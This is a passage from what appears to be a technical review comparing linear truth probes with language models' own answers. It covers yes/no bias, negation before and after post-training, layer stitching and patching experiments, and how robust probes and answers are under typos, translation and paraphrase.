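| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Choice limited to YES or NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

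The gap between a probe and a model's written answers can also mislead when the model doesn't follow the answer format. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's, mostly because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted those as errors. Anyone comparing the probe with the written answers would have wrongly concluded that the larger model concealed more.

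The probe still has a small advantage. Qwen3-4B gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right about 63% of them, or 52. Since the probe was right 95.0% of the time overall, it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly. When the two disagreed, the probe was therefore right more often than the model, but it was still often wrong.

Letting Qwen3-0.6B reason in writing before it answers narrows the gap further. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, it answered 90.2% of the questions correctly, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. The reasoning lets the model do more computation, so the improvement isn't just a change of threshold.

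Another option is to train the model on the labels that the probe received. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) did this for questions about geometric relations. Correcting the model's preference for particular answer words narrowed but did not close the gap between the probe and the answers, and light fine-tuning improved the answers substantially. But fine-tuning can change the hidden states too, so the improvement doesn't prove that the original model's only problem was in turning its hidden states into answers.

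A trained probe may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On standard tests, probes trained on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. Both may detect properties of the question that any capable model represents.

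### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin to distinguish three situations. In miscalibration, the margin ranks statements well but the threshold is wrong, so changing the threshold fixes the answers. In misalignment, the probe ranks statements well but the margin doesn't, because the model's output weights don't pick up the direction that separates true statements from false ones. This is the only case that requires access to the hidden states. In absence, neither the probe nor the margin ranks statements much better than chance, and there may be nothing to recover, or nothing that a linear probe can find.

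Higher probe accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the first two. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes for the correct option were more accurate than the models' choices, which could happen in either case.

To test the scheme, Villuri and colleagues created a task in which no false conclusion can sound implausible. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and each candidate conclusion states where it ends up. Each false conclusion gives the true end point of another path with the same number of moves. A probe given only the candidate conclusion did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.500.

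Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is consistent with the model lacking the information. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Most of what the probe detected on these short paths was missing from the margin, so a new threshold could not recover it. The threshold therefore explains these results much less well than it explains the logic results.

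In a case outside these three, Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the margin's AUC was 0.03, an almost completely reversed ranking that no threshold can correct. Laubrock also found reversed rankings when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text.

Villuri and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on synthetic tasks in English. Larger models can also be biased towards yes or no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current instruction-tuned and reasoning models lean strongly towards one answer, and that the direction depends on the model.

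A shifted threshold explains only part of the gap in some of these other cases. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave newer Qwen3.5 models logic problems with the possible answers "true", "false" and "unknown". On problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, the 9B model chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. Adding constants, fitted without labels, to the scores of two of the answers raised its accuracy from 33% to 60%. Fitting them on just 25 examples gave 58%. A probe reached 83%, so the constants closed a little over half of the gap.

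Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy that does not shrink in larger models. They described worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked models yes/no questions about cause and effect. Probes were right at least 97% of the time in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while the models' answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Two of the models answered yes to all 80 questions.

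Ding and Zhang warn that the correct answer partly coincided with the format of the question, which a probe could have picked up. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time when it chose between two labelled arrows, one for each direction of cause and effect, so its output could express the verdict when the question had a different form. They don't report how well the yes/no margin ranked the items, so the failure could be miscalibration or misalignment.

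## Negated statements before and after post-training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by first training it to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding preferred or correct answers. Laubrock compared base models with their post-trained versions to test whether post-training changes what the hidden states contain or how the model uses them to answer.

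For negated statements in his study, one base model's answers ranked false statements above true ones. Changing the threshold cannot fix this error, but post-training corrected the order.

### One prompt for the probe and the answer

The statements are 748 pairs from Marks and Tegmark, each with one true and one false negated statement about the same city, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and "The city of Bokaro is not in India". Each prompt has a question about whether the following statement is true or false, then the statement, then an instruction to answer with one word. The answer's score is its log-odds, the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", averaged over both orders of the options.

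The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. The probe and the answer therefore had the same input, which avoids comparing a bare statement with a question. Laubrock tested the probe on pairs he had left out of its training, but it had still been trained on other labelled negated statements, with no equivalent training for the model's answers.

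The six models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters. For three of them, the developers also published the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. These are the d' values, where 4.54 is the ceiling and means that all or nearly all true statements outranked the false ones:

| Model | Answer, base | Answer, fine-tuned | Answer, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
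| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored at ceiling in every base model, while the answers ranged from perfect to worse than guessing. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered well before post-training. OLMo 3 got slightly worse afterward, although its d' of 3.80 still corresponds to an AUC of 0.996. The Gemma base models are weak evidence because they put only 18% and 25% of their probability on "True" and "False" together, so their scores describe a small part of what they would have written. OLMo 2 and Apertus are the clear cases of improvement. Both improved during supervised fine-tuning, with no further gain in the later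 stages.

### Why a new threshold would not help Apertus

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to nearly every statement, much as Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every question about logic. This suggests that a badly placed threshold was part of the problem, but Apertus also tended to give false statements higher scores than true ones. Its d' of −0.88 corresponds to an AUC of 0.27, which means that a true statement scored higher than a false one in only 27% of comparisons.

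Suppose the log-odds are −3.0 for "Bokaro is not in China", which is true, and −2.5 for "Bokaro is not in India", which is false. With the threshold at 0, the model rejects both statements. Lowering the threshold to −2.75 makes it accept only the false one.

If the scores of true and false statements follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their means would raise OLMo 2's accuracy from about 50% to 66%. The same correction, which helped Qwen3-0.6B, would lower Apertus's accuracy from about 50% to 33%.

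Prompt wording also matters. When Laubrock put the statement before the question, the base models did worse, with a d' of −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus. The fine-tuned versions still did well, at 3.42 and 4.54.

### Two probes with opposite verdicts

The perfect probe scores could mean that the base models represented which negated statements were true, even though their answers didn't reflect this. Laubrock takes the scores to show that the combination of fact and negation is available at the last token. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the statements all follow one template that contains "not", so each is true exactly when the city and the country don't match. A probe trained on these statements can succeed by detecting a match and counting it as a sign of falsehood, even if the model has never applied the "not".

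A second probe makes this explanation more plausible. Laubrock trained it on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and tested it on the negated ones:

| Model | d' on negated statements | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | −1.28 | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Apertus, base | −1.43 | 0.16 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | 3.05 | 0.98 |

In the base models, the probe trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones backwards. According to Laubrock, the probe's direction encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of negation. After fine-tuning, the ranking was correct in both models, though only weakly in OLMo 2.

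For the base version of Apertus, the probe trained on negated statements indicates that the model takes "Bokaro is not in China" to be true, while the probe trained on plain statements usually rates "Bokaro is not in India" as more likely to be true. Both probes read hidden states from the same model and were trained with correct labels. Preferring the first probe because its outputs are correct would mean using the researcher's knowledge of geography to decide what the model believes. The model's answers also ranked the statements backwards in this case, but Laubrock did not test whether they matched the second probe's outputs on individual items.

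Laubrock also tested which directions in the hidden states affected the answers. He shifted the hidden state at the last token along the direction from the average false negated statement to the average true one. In both fine-tuned models, this moved the answer towards the correct verdict more than nearly all of 100 control directions did. In the base models, the effect was no larger than that of many controls. The information that the negated-statement probe used successfully therefore had little detectable influence on the base models' answers. He treats the test as a consistency check, because shifting a hidden state at the last token largely reproduces the difference that the answers already show.

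A probe trained on both plain and negated statements would help show what the base models represent. A matching city and country make a plain statement true and a negated one false, so no weighted sum of "the city and country match" and "the sentence contains *not*" can classify all four kinds of statement correctly. A linear probe could classify all four kinds correctly for new cities only if the model had already combined these two features. The general truth direction that Vicidomini found in Qwen2.5-1.5B passed a test of this kind. Laubrock reports no such probe for OLMo 2 or Apertus.

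### Estimating the contradictions

Laubrock doesn't count how often a readout contradicts itself. Each of his pairs contains two negated statements about a city, not a statement and its negation, and d' ignores where the threshold lies. But his figures allow a rough estimate. The answers of both models ranked plain city statements almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning. If a readout gets every plain statement right, it contradicts itself exactly when it gets the negated version wrong. Assume also that the plain-statement probe gets the plain statements right, that scores follow normal curves of equal width, and that each readout has a threshold midway between true and false, set separately for plain and negated statements. The shares of contradictory pairs would then be:

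| Model | Answer | Probe trained on plain statements |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 34% | 74% |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | 5% | 37% |
| Apertus, base | 67% | 76% |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | about 1% | 6% |

On these assumptions, the answers are more consistent than the probe in all four cases. A probe trained on negated statements would look far more consistent, but this would mean using one probe for plain statements and another for their negations, each trained to give the right label. The estimates don't show what verdicts the models would give with their own thresholds. A base model that rejects nearly every negated statement contradicts itself whenever it also rejects the plain version.

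### Other comparisons of base and post-trained models

The reversal in these base models occurred two thirds of the way through the layers, much later than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Poulis and colleagues found it in early layers. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so post-training may help explain why their probes recovered so early. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in LLaMA-2-13B, a base model, Marks and Tegmark found that plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in early layers and in the same direction in later ones.

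Bao and colleagues found much smaller differences between the base and post-trained versions they tested. Only Llama-3.1-70B did better after post-training, and only by one topic. But their pass mark was an AUC above 0.5, so OLMo 2's rise from 0.18 to 0.69 would count as an improvement, while a further rise from 0.69 to 0.98 would not. They also read hidden states from bare statements, whereas Laubrock read them after the model had seen a question and an instruction to answer.

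A probe direction can also persist through post-training without tracking truth. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed mass-mean directions in Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training and found them very similar. A probe from the base model classified the final model's hidden states about as well as that model's own probe did, with accuracies of 96% and 95% on statements about cities. They conclude that post-training generally preserves the internal representation of truthfulness. But none of the six sets of statements in this comparison were negated. A direction that tracked only whether a city and a country match would have done just as well on the city statements, and would have failed on negated ones in both models.

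Their figures also show that the hidden states changed even though the direction was stable. The base model's probe classified 81% of the city statements correctly in the base model, but 96% in the final model.

### Combining the layers of two models

The next step was to find which layers fine-tuning had changed in a way that improved the answers. OLMo 2 and Apertus each have 32 layers, and fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the base and fine-tuned versions are similar enough to exchange layers. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, passes the hidden states between them unchanged, and tests the hybrid on the questions. If fine-tuning had only improved how the last layers turn hidden states into an answer, a hybrid with fine-tuned upper layers would answer well even with the base model's lower layers.

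That is not what happened. Laubrock ran these tests on 300 pairs, for which the highest possible d' is 4.15:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus, d' |
|---|---|---|
| None | All fine-tuned | 4.15 |
| First 8 from base | Fine-tuned | 4.15 |
| First 12 from base | Fine-tuned | 1.33 |
| First 16 from base | Fine-tuned | −0.94 |
| First 8 fine-tuned | Base | 1.21 |
| First 12 fine-tuned | Base | 4.15 |

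In Apertus, the ranking was perfect when the bottom 12 layers were fine-tuned and the upper 20 came from the base model. When the bottom 16 layers came from the base model, the 16 fine-tuned layers above them could not correct the order at all. In OLMo 2, d' similarly fell from 3.76 with 8 base layers below the fine-tuned ones to 0.38 with 16. The correction therefore depended mainly on layers 9 to 16, with some contribution from lower layers in Apertus.

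This result makes it harder to argue that the base version of Apertus represented the right verdict but output the wrong one. The probe with the perfect score read a layer well above the ones that needed to change, and the layers that produce the answer worked well once the lower layers supplied different hidden states. The base model may have mostly passed on whether the city and country matched, and fine-tuning may have changed the lower layers so that they applied the negation. Laubrock describes this as a change in how the model reads out what it represents, but notes that the change reaches far below the final stages.

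Stitching shows which weights account for the difference between two models, but not necessarily where the computation happens. Hybrids can also have effects of their own. OLMo 2 with 8 base layers reached 3.76, compared with 3.20 for the fully fine-tuned model on the same pairs. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models and tested them on a task where fine-tuning had hardly changed the results. Nearly all the hybrids scored within or close to the range of the two originals.

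Late layers can cause errors in other tasks. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compared the models' scores for two answers, one right for the negated sentence and one right for the plain version. OLMo 2 preferred the right answer in 96% of plain sentences but only 54% of negated ones. Adding the negation moved its scores in the right direction 98% of the time, but often not far enough to change the answer.

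Zhou and colleagues then stopped the attention components in the later layers from using the earlier words of the prompt. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated sentences rose to 69%, and the other models improved by 8 to 21 percentage points. These gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the starting layer that worked best for each model. Still, they suggest that the later layers were promoting the answer that fits the sentence without the negation. Models may fail at one stage when completing a sentence and at another when judging one.

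### Which words carried the repair

Stitching replaces the hidden states of the whole prompt at once, while activation patching replaces them only at chosen words. Laubrock ran one version of a model on a prompt, saved its hidden states at one layer, and inserted some of them into the other version as it processed the same prompt. If the fine-tuned model's hidden states at the statement are enough to make the base model answer correctly, those states contain the change that corrects the answer at that layer.

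At layer 16, most or all of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models lay in the hidden states of the words after the statement, which were only the instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". Inserting the fine-tuned models' hidden states for those words into the base models raised them from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. Inserting the base models' hidden states into the fine-tuned models lowered them from 3.20 to 1.07 in OLMo 2 and from 4.15 to −1.09 in Apertus.

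Earlier layers gave different results in OLMo 2. The table shows what share of the difference between the base and fine-tuned versions each exchange transferred to the base model, measured on 100 pairs. The shares don't add up to 100% because each comes from a separate exchange.

| Layer | Statement | Words after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
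| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Most of the repair was in the statement's hidden states at layer 12 and in those of the words after it by layer 16. The same happened when the statement came before the question, so having the question earlier in the prompt cannot explain why OLMo 2 encoded the statement differently. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation.

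In Apertus, the statement never accounted for more than 23% of the repair, while the words after it already accounted for 96% at layer 10. The negation therefore seems to have taken effect mainly as the model gathered information for its answer. A probe on the statement could miss most of this change in Apertus but detect it in OLMo 2, even though both models' answers improved.

The Gemma models differed again. In Gemma 3 12B, the hidden states at the statement accounted for at most 45% of the repair, while those at the instruction and question before it accounted for 90% at layer 16 of 48. Since information only flows forwards, these earlier hidden states can't contain anything about Bokaro or India. They can only affect how the model processes the statement. In Gemma 3 4B, inserting the post-trained model's hidden states at the statement into the base model transferred at most 19% of the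 repair, but inserting the base model's into the post-trained model removed nearly all of it. So the repair required the new representation of the statement, but that representation wasn't enough by itself. Both results call for caution because the Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False" at all.

By about the middle of the network, the repair was located at the words after the statement in all four models. Some of it may have come from the statement in earlier layers, so patching shows where the difference is at a given layer, not which computation produced it.

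### Facts without negation

Laubrock repeated the comparison with 748 pairs of plain statements on diverse facts. Here the probes were far from perfect, and the answers were already close to them:

| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Probe, final | Answer, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 1.79 | 2.05 | 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 1.41 | 2.09 | 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.89 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.34 |
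| Gemma 3 4B | 1.82 | 0.81 | 1.93 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.24 | 1.64 | 2.26 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.15 | 1.77 |

The probe outscored the model's answers by 0.28 to 0.54 in the base models and by 0.21 to 0.41 in the final ones. These ranges exclude the Gemma models, whose base versions again put little probability on the two answer words. Some of the probe's lead may come from the labelled examples that only it received.

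Laubrock concludes that post-training improved answers that fell short of what the model represented, but not answers limited by what it knew. The results also fit the simpler account of the city probes. To judge a plain statement, a model only needs to register whether its parts belong together, and the base models could do that. But OLMo 2 and Apertus could not reliably apply "not". On either account, the large gap between probe and answer on negated city statements was not a general feature of how these models handle facts.

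### What the training examples taught

Post-training does not always bring answers closer to probes. In the main part of the study, Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average.

One possible reason is the training data. OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, and Apertus's included an estimated 2,300. A keyword search of both sets found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text.

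To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news text. On new news texts, the answers reached a d' of 4.28 after training with correct labels, compared with 0.13 after training with random ones. The probes changed little where they read the text itself. On short chat messages, training with the correct labels pushed the answers below chance, to a d' of −0.58, because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. A few thousand examples can therefore determine which features the answers depend on. Laubrock did not run this experiment with negation, so the true/false examples are only a plausible cause of the repair.

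The improvement may be just as narrow, since it concerns sentences of one form, about cities and countries, with "True" and "False" as the only answers. Current models still often answer open questions as if a "not" weren't there. Yoon and colleagues reduced these failures with further training that requires a larger change in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer.

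## Typos, word order and translation: probes compared with P(True)

Unlike negation, a typo, an odd word order or a translation should not change the verdict on a statement. Haller and colleagues applied such changes to the same statements and compared linear probes, non-linear probes and P(True) in ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They wanted to find out why language models can get familiar questions wrong when the wording is unfamiliar. A model might encode the fact but fail to use it, or its encoding might depend on the wording in its training data.

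They conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle, because true and false statements became harder to separate in the hidden states as the wording got stranger. The probes degraded somewhat less than P(True) in Llama-3.1-8B but much more in Llama-3.1-70B, so the results are mixed on whether probes hold up better than answers.

### Measuring how strange a statement looks

The statements came from four datasets. Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset contains short factual sentences. The other three contain questions: TruthfulQA, MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) and OpenBookQA (science questions that require some reasoning). Haller and colleagues turned these into statements by joining each question to one of its candidate answers, right or wrong.

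They then made altered versions of each dataset. They inserted one to five random typing errors, or added stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters. They inverted the word order in the style of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated the text into French and Spanish with a translation model. They also negated the statements and swapped the labels.

To place these changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

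perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10. Haller and colleagues take high perplexity as a sign that a text differs from what the model saw in training. They could check this for OLMo because its training data is public. Versions of the text with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

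For each model, dataset and readout, they fitted a straight line to the results, with one point for each version of the dataset:

AUC = a + β × average perplexity

A slope β of zero means that strange wording makes no difference, and a steep negative slope means that the readout gets worse quickly as the wording gets stranger. Haller and colleagues call the slope standardised, but some of their slopes reach −5.30. If both quantities were standardised, β would equal their correlation and could not fall below −1. It is therefore safest to compare the slopes of readouts within one model and dataset, where the perplexities are the same.

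A readout that starts near chance also looks robust, because it has little accuracy to lose. On MMLU's virology questions, the non-linear probe started with an AUC of only 0.59 and had a slope of −0.05, while on high-school world history it started at 0.83 and had a slope of −2.04. A probe that only guessed would have a slope of exactly zero. The linear probes on the two Gemma models may have been guessing, since seven of their eight slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00.

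### The reversal in the largest model

In Llama-3.1-8B, all three readouts had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for P(True). Haller and colleagues report −0.43 for the linear probe in their text but for the non-linear probe in their tables. The standard errors are 0.07 to 0.09, so each probe's advantage over P(True) is less than twice its standard error if the errors are independent.

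These are the slopes for three Llama models, as the tables give them:

| Model | Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | True-False | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | True-False | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | −1.13 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
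| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | −3.35 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

In the 70B model, P(True) had a flatter slope than either probe on all four datasets, but its slope did not consistently flatten with scale. From 8B to 70B, it barely changed on OpenBookQA (from −0.78 to −0.73) and got slightly steeper on TruthfulQA (from −1.25 to −1.36).

Neither the linear probe nor P(True) is generally steadier. Across the 32 combinations of model and dataset for the eight models other than Gemma, the probe had the flatter slope in 13 and P(True) in 19. But 12 of those 19 come from Llama-3.2-1B and the two oldest OLMo models, where P(True) may have had such low accuracy to begin with that it could not fall much.

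The choice of layers may explain some of the 70B model's poor result. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from the end and the last, then kept whichever worked best on the original statements. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, these are spread across the second half. The 70B model has 80 layers, so they tried no layer between about a third of the way up and the last tenth. A layer in that gap might have better separated true garbled statements from false ones.

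Each model also has its own perplexity scale. If a typo raises perplexity less in a larger model, the same loss of AUC produces a steeper slope. This could exaggerate the difference between the 8B and 70B probes, but it can't explain why the probes and P(True) differ within the 70B model.

### What retraining does to the comparison

Haller and colleagues trained new probes for every altered version of the statements. For example, they trained a probe on five sixths of the Spanish statements, tested it on the remaining sixth, and repeated this until they had tested every statement. The resulting AUC measures whether a probe can still separate true Spanish statements from false ones. It doesn't show whether a probe trained on English would classify "Bokaro is in India" the same way in both languages, because two probes can each have a perfect AUC and point in opposite directions.

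They chose this design because a fixed probe that fails on Spanish may have learned something peculiar to English, so its failure is weak evidence about the model. If a probe trained on Spanish also fails, the information has become harder to find in the hidden states.

The results still give some evidence about fixed probes. Retraining lets the weights adapt to the new wording, so a fixed probe at the same layer should rarely do better than a retrained one. If the retrained probe's AUC drops, a fixed probe's AUC would normally drop at least as far, but if the retrained probe's AUC holds steady, a fixed probe could do well or fail completely.

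Unlike the probes, which were fitted to labelled examples of each alteration, P(True) relied on a prompt with six worked examples, after which the model chose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Nobody refitted the model's output weights to misspelled or translated statements. The probes' small lead in the 8B model might have vanished if they had stayed fixed too.

P(True) had a different advantage. The probe reads the last token of the statement, which may itself contain a typo or a stray comma. P(True) comes from the end of a prompt that always closes with the same typo-free words, so the model has several more tokens to interpret the garbled statement.

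P(True) is also a linear readout of a hidden state, the last one in the prompt. If P(True) and the probes started from similar AUCs, P(True)'s flatter slope means that this state still distinguished true from false when the states the probes read no longer did so as well. The 70B model therefore had not lost the fact, but the fact was harder to read from the last token of a misspelled statement, at the layers Haller and colleagues tried, than from the point where the model was about to answer.

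The decline also occurs on questions the model answers correctly. Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with Llama-3.1-8B, using only questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary multiple-choice format. The AUCs were higher, but they declined at about the same rate or slightly faster, with slopes of −0.67 instead of −0.53 for the non-linear probe and −0.67 instead of −0.59 for P(True).

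### Negation and translation

Negation produced the clearest difference between the probes and P(True). In Llama-3.1-8B, negating the True-False statements left their perplexity and the AUC of both probes unchanged, but P(True) dropped noticeably. Haller and colleagues infer that the hidden states are robust to negation, and that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated sentences came from the probes they had trained.

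Retraining weakens this inference. Like one of Laubrock's probes, a probe trained only on negated statements can succeed by treating a match between the parts of a statement as a sign that the statement is false. In the invented example with two numbers per hidden state, a retrained probe would still have an AUC of 1 on negated statements, while the fixed probe contradicts itself on every pair.

No one reversed P(True)'s weights for the negated statements, so its drop is evidence that the model's answers were worse on negated statements than on plain ones. The probes' steady AUC isn't evidence that they handled negation better, because their weights were reversed for those statements.

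Translation had the opposite pattern, hardly raising perplexity but reducing the AUC more than such a small rise would suggest. This may be because models split French and Spanish words into more tokens, and the tokens after the first are easy to predict. Average perplexity can then stay low even though the text is less familiar.

Some of the loss may also come from alterations that change a sentence's meaning, although Haller and colleagues call them meaning-preserving. A translation model makes mistakes, and a single wrong letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq". The original label then no longer fits the sentence, so a readout that judges the altered sentence correctly gets a lower AUC. This affects both probes and P(True), so it matters more for the claim that knowledge is brittle than for the comparison between the two methods.

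### Fixed probes and reworded text

Haller and colleagues left out ordinary paraphrases because it is hard to generate many of them automatically without changing the meaning. Other researchers have tested fixed probes on reworded text, with very different results.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) contains the mildest test, which only added phrases such as "Simply put" or "In other words" before an unchanged answer. Probes trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones had an AUC of 0.998 on the training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The drop of 0.07 combines the effect of the added phrases with the effect of moving to new questions, so the phrases alone may have lowered the AUC very little.

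At the other extreme, Zolfaghari (2026) found that a fixed direction did little better than chance after rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* compares two fine-tuned versions of each of five models, one trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes told the two versions' hidden states apart with an AUC of at least 0.9997, but the same direction reached only 0.52 to 0.59 on 106 held-out questions after rewording.

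This isn't good evidence that truth probes fail under paraphrase. The probes learned to tell two fine-tuned models apart rather than to tell true statements from false ones within one model. A probe can tell two models apart even when their fine-tuning had nothing to do with honesty. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of a model on random data, a probe could still distinguish them with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00.

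The results also suggest a cause other than wording. Replacing single words, restructuring the sentence and translating it into another language and back all gave nearly the same AUC (0.587, 0.593 and 0.579 in Llama-3.1-8B). Yet the AUC stayed between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU's biology, philosophy and mathematics questions, which differ from the training questions far more than a paraphrase does. Zolfaghari mentions that the paraphrase test may have used fine-tuned versions with different settings from the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. If so, the probe was trained on one pair of models and tested on another, and it would have failed with any wording.

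### One fixed probe is steadier than the answers, another isn't

Jang and colleagues compared fixed probes with the models' own verdicts under the same rewordings of the instruction. They left the statement unchanged, so this is only a partial test of paraphrase consistency. With five entirely new wordings of the question about whether an answer is correct, a fixed probe had an average AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.814 for a probe fitted to the new wordings.

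Changing how the model had to answer made more difference. Jang and colleagues trained both a mass-mean probe and a logistic probe on prompts that asked for "Yes" or "No", then tested them on other formats:

| Answer format | Model's verdict | Mass-mean probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.824 |
| True or False | 0.779 | 0.815 | 0.811 |
| A for correct, B for incorrect | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
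| B for correct, A for incorrect | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.756 |

Between the first and last rows, the verdict's AUC fell by 0.062, the mass-mean probe's by 0.023 and the logistic probe's by 0.068. Both probes used the same hidden states and training labels, but only the mass-mean probe was steadier than the model's answers, so a probe's consistency depends partly on how the researcher fits it.

The penalty on large weights also affects how well the probe transfers between formats. With the weakest penalty Jang and colleagues tried, the logistic probe still had an AUC of 0.79 on the format it was trained on but only 0.62 on the last format. A researcher who tuned the penalty for accuracy on a single wording would not have chosen the setting that transferred best.

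Both the verdict and the mass-mean probe did worse when the instruction reversed the meaning of "Yes" and "No", for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect or by making "No" mean correct. Averaged over four such changes, AUC fell by 0.127 for the verdict and 0.129 for the probe. The verdict failed when the model ignored the reversal, while the probe failed when the model followed it.

A probe on the last layer seems to partly detect whether the model is about to write "Yes". When the question is negated and the model correctly switches from "Yes" to "No", the probe's output switches too, even though the correctness of the proposed answer hasn't changed. In Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, negating the question lowered the fixed probe's AUC from 0.859 to 0.174, so it usually ranked correct answers below incorrect ones. As noted earlier, a probe halfway through the layers avoided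 this problem.

### How often paraphrases change the answer

Researchers have tested answers on actual paraphrases much more thoroughly. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B about 600 multiple-choice school science questions. Each model answered the original questions and the other model's paraphrases of them. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases.

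Paraphrasing turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse, but both happened. Navarro Carranza doesn't count these changes, but Mistral got 84% of the easier questions right in the original wording and 74% in the new one, so between 10% and 42% of its answers must have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because some paraphrases added or dropped information. The automatic checks looked only at whether the new question was long enough and differed from the old one.

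Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more strictly. They kept a paraphrase only if a language model confirmed that it asked for the same information as the original and a second model confirmed that the two implied each other. Human annotators judged 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked to be equivalent. The team tested 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 families, and always took the most probable answer to rule out random variation.

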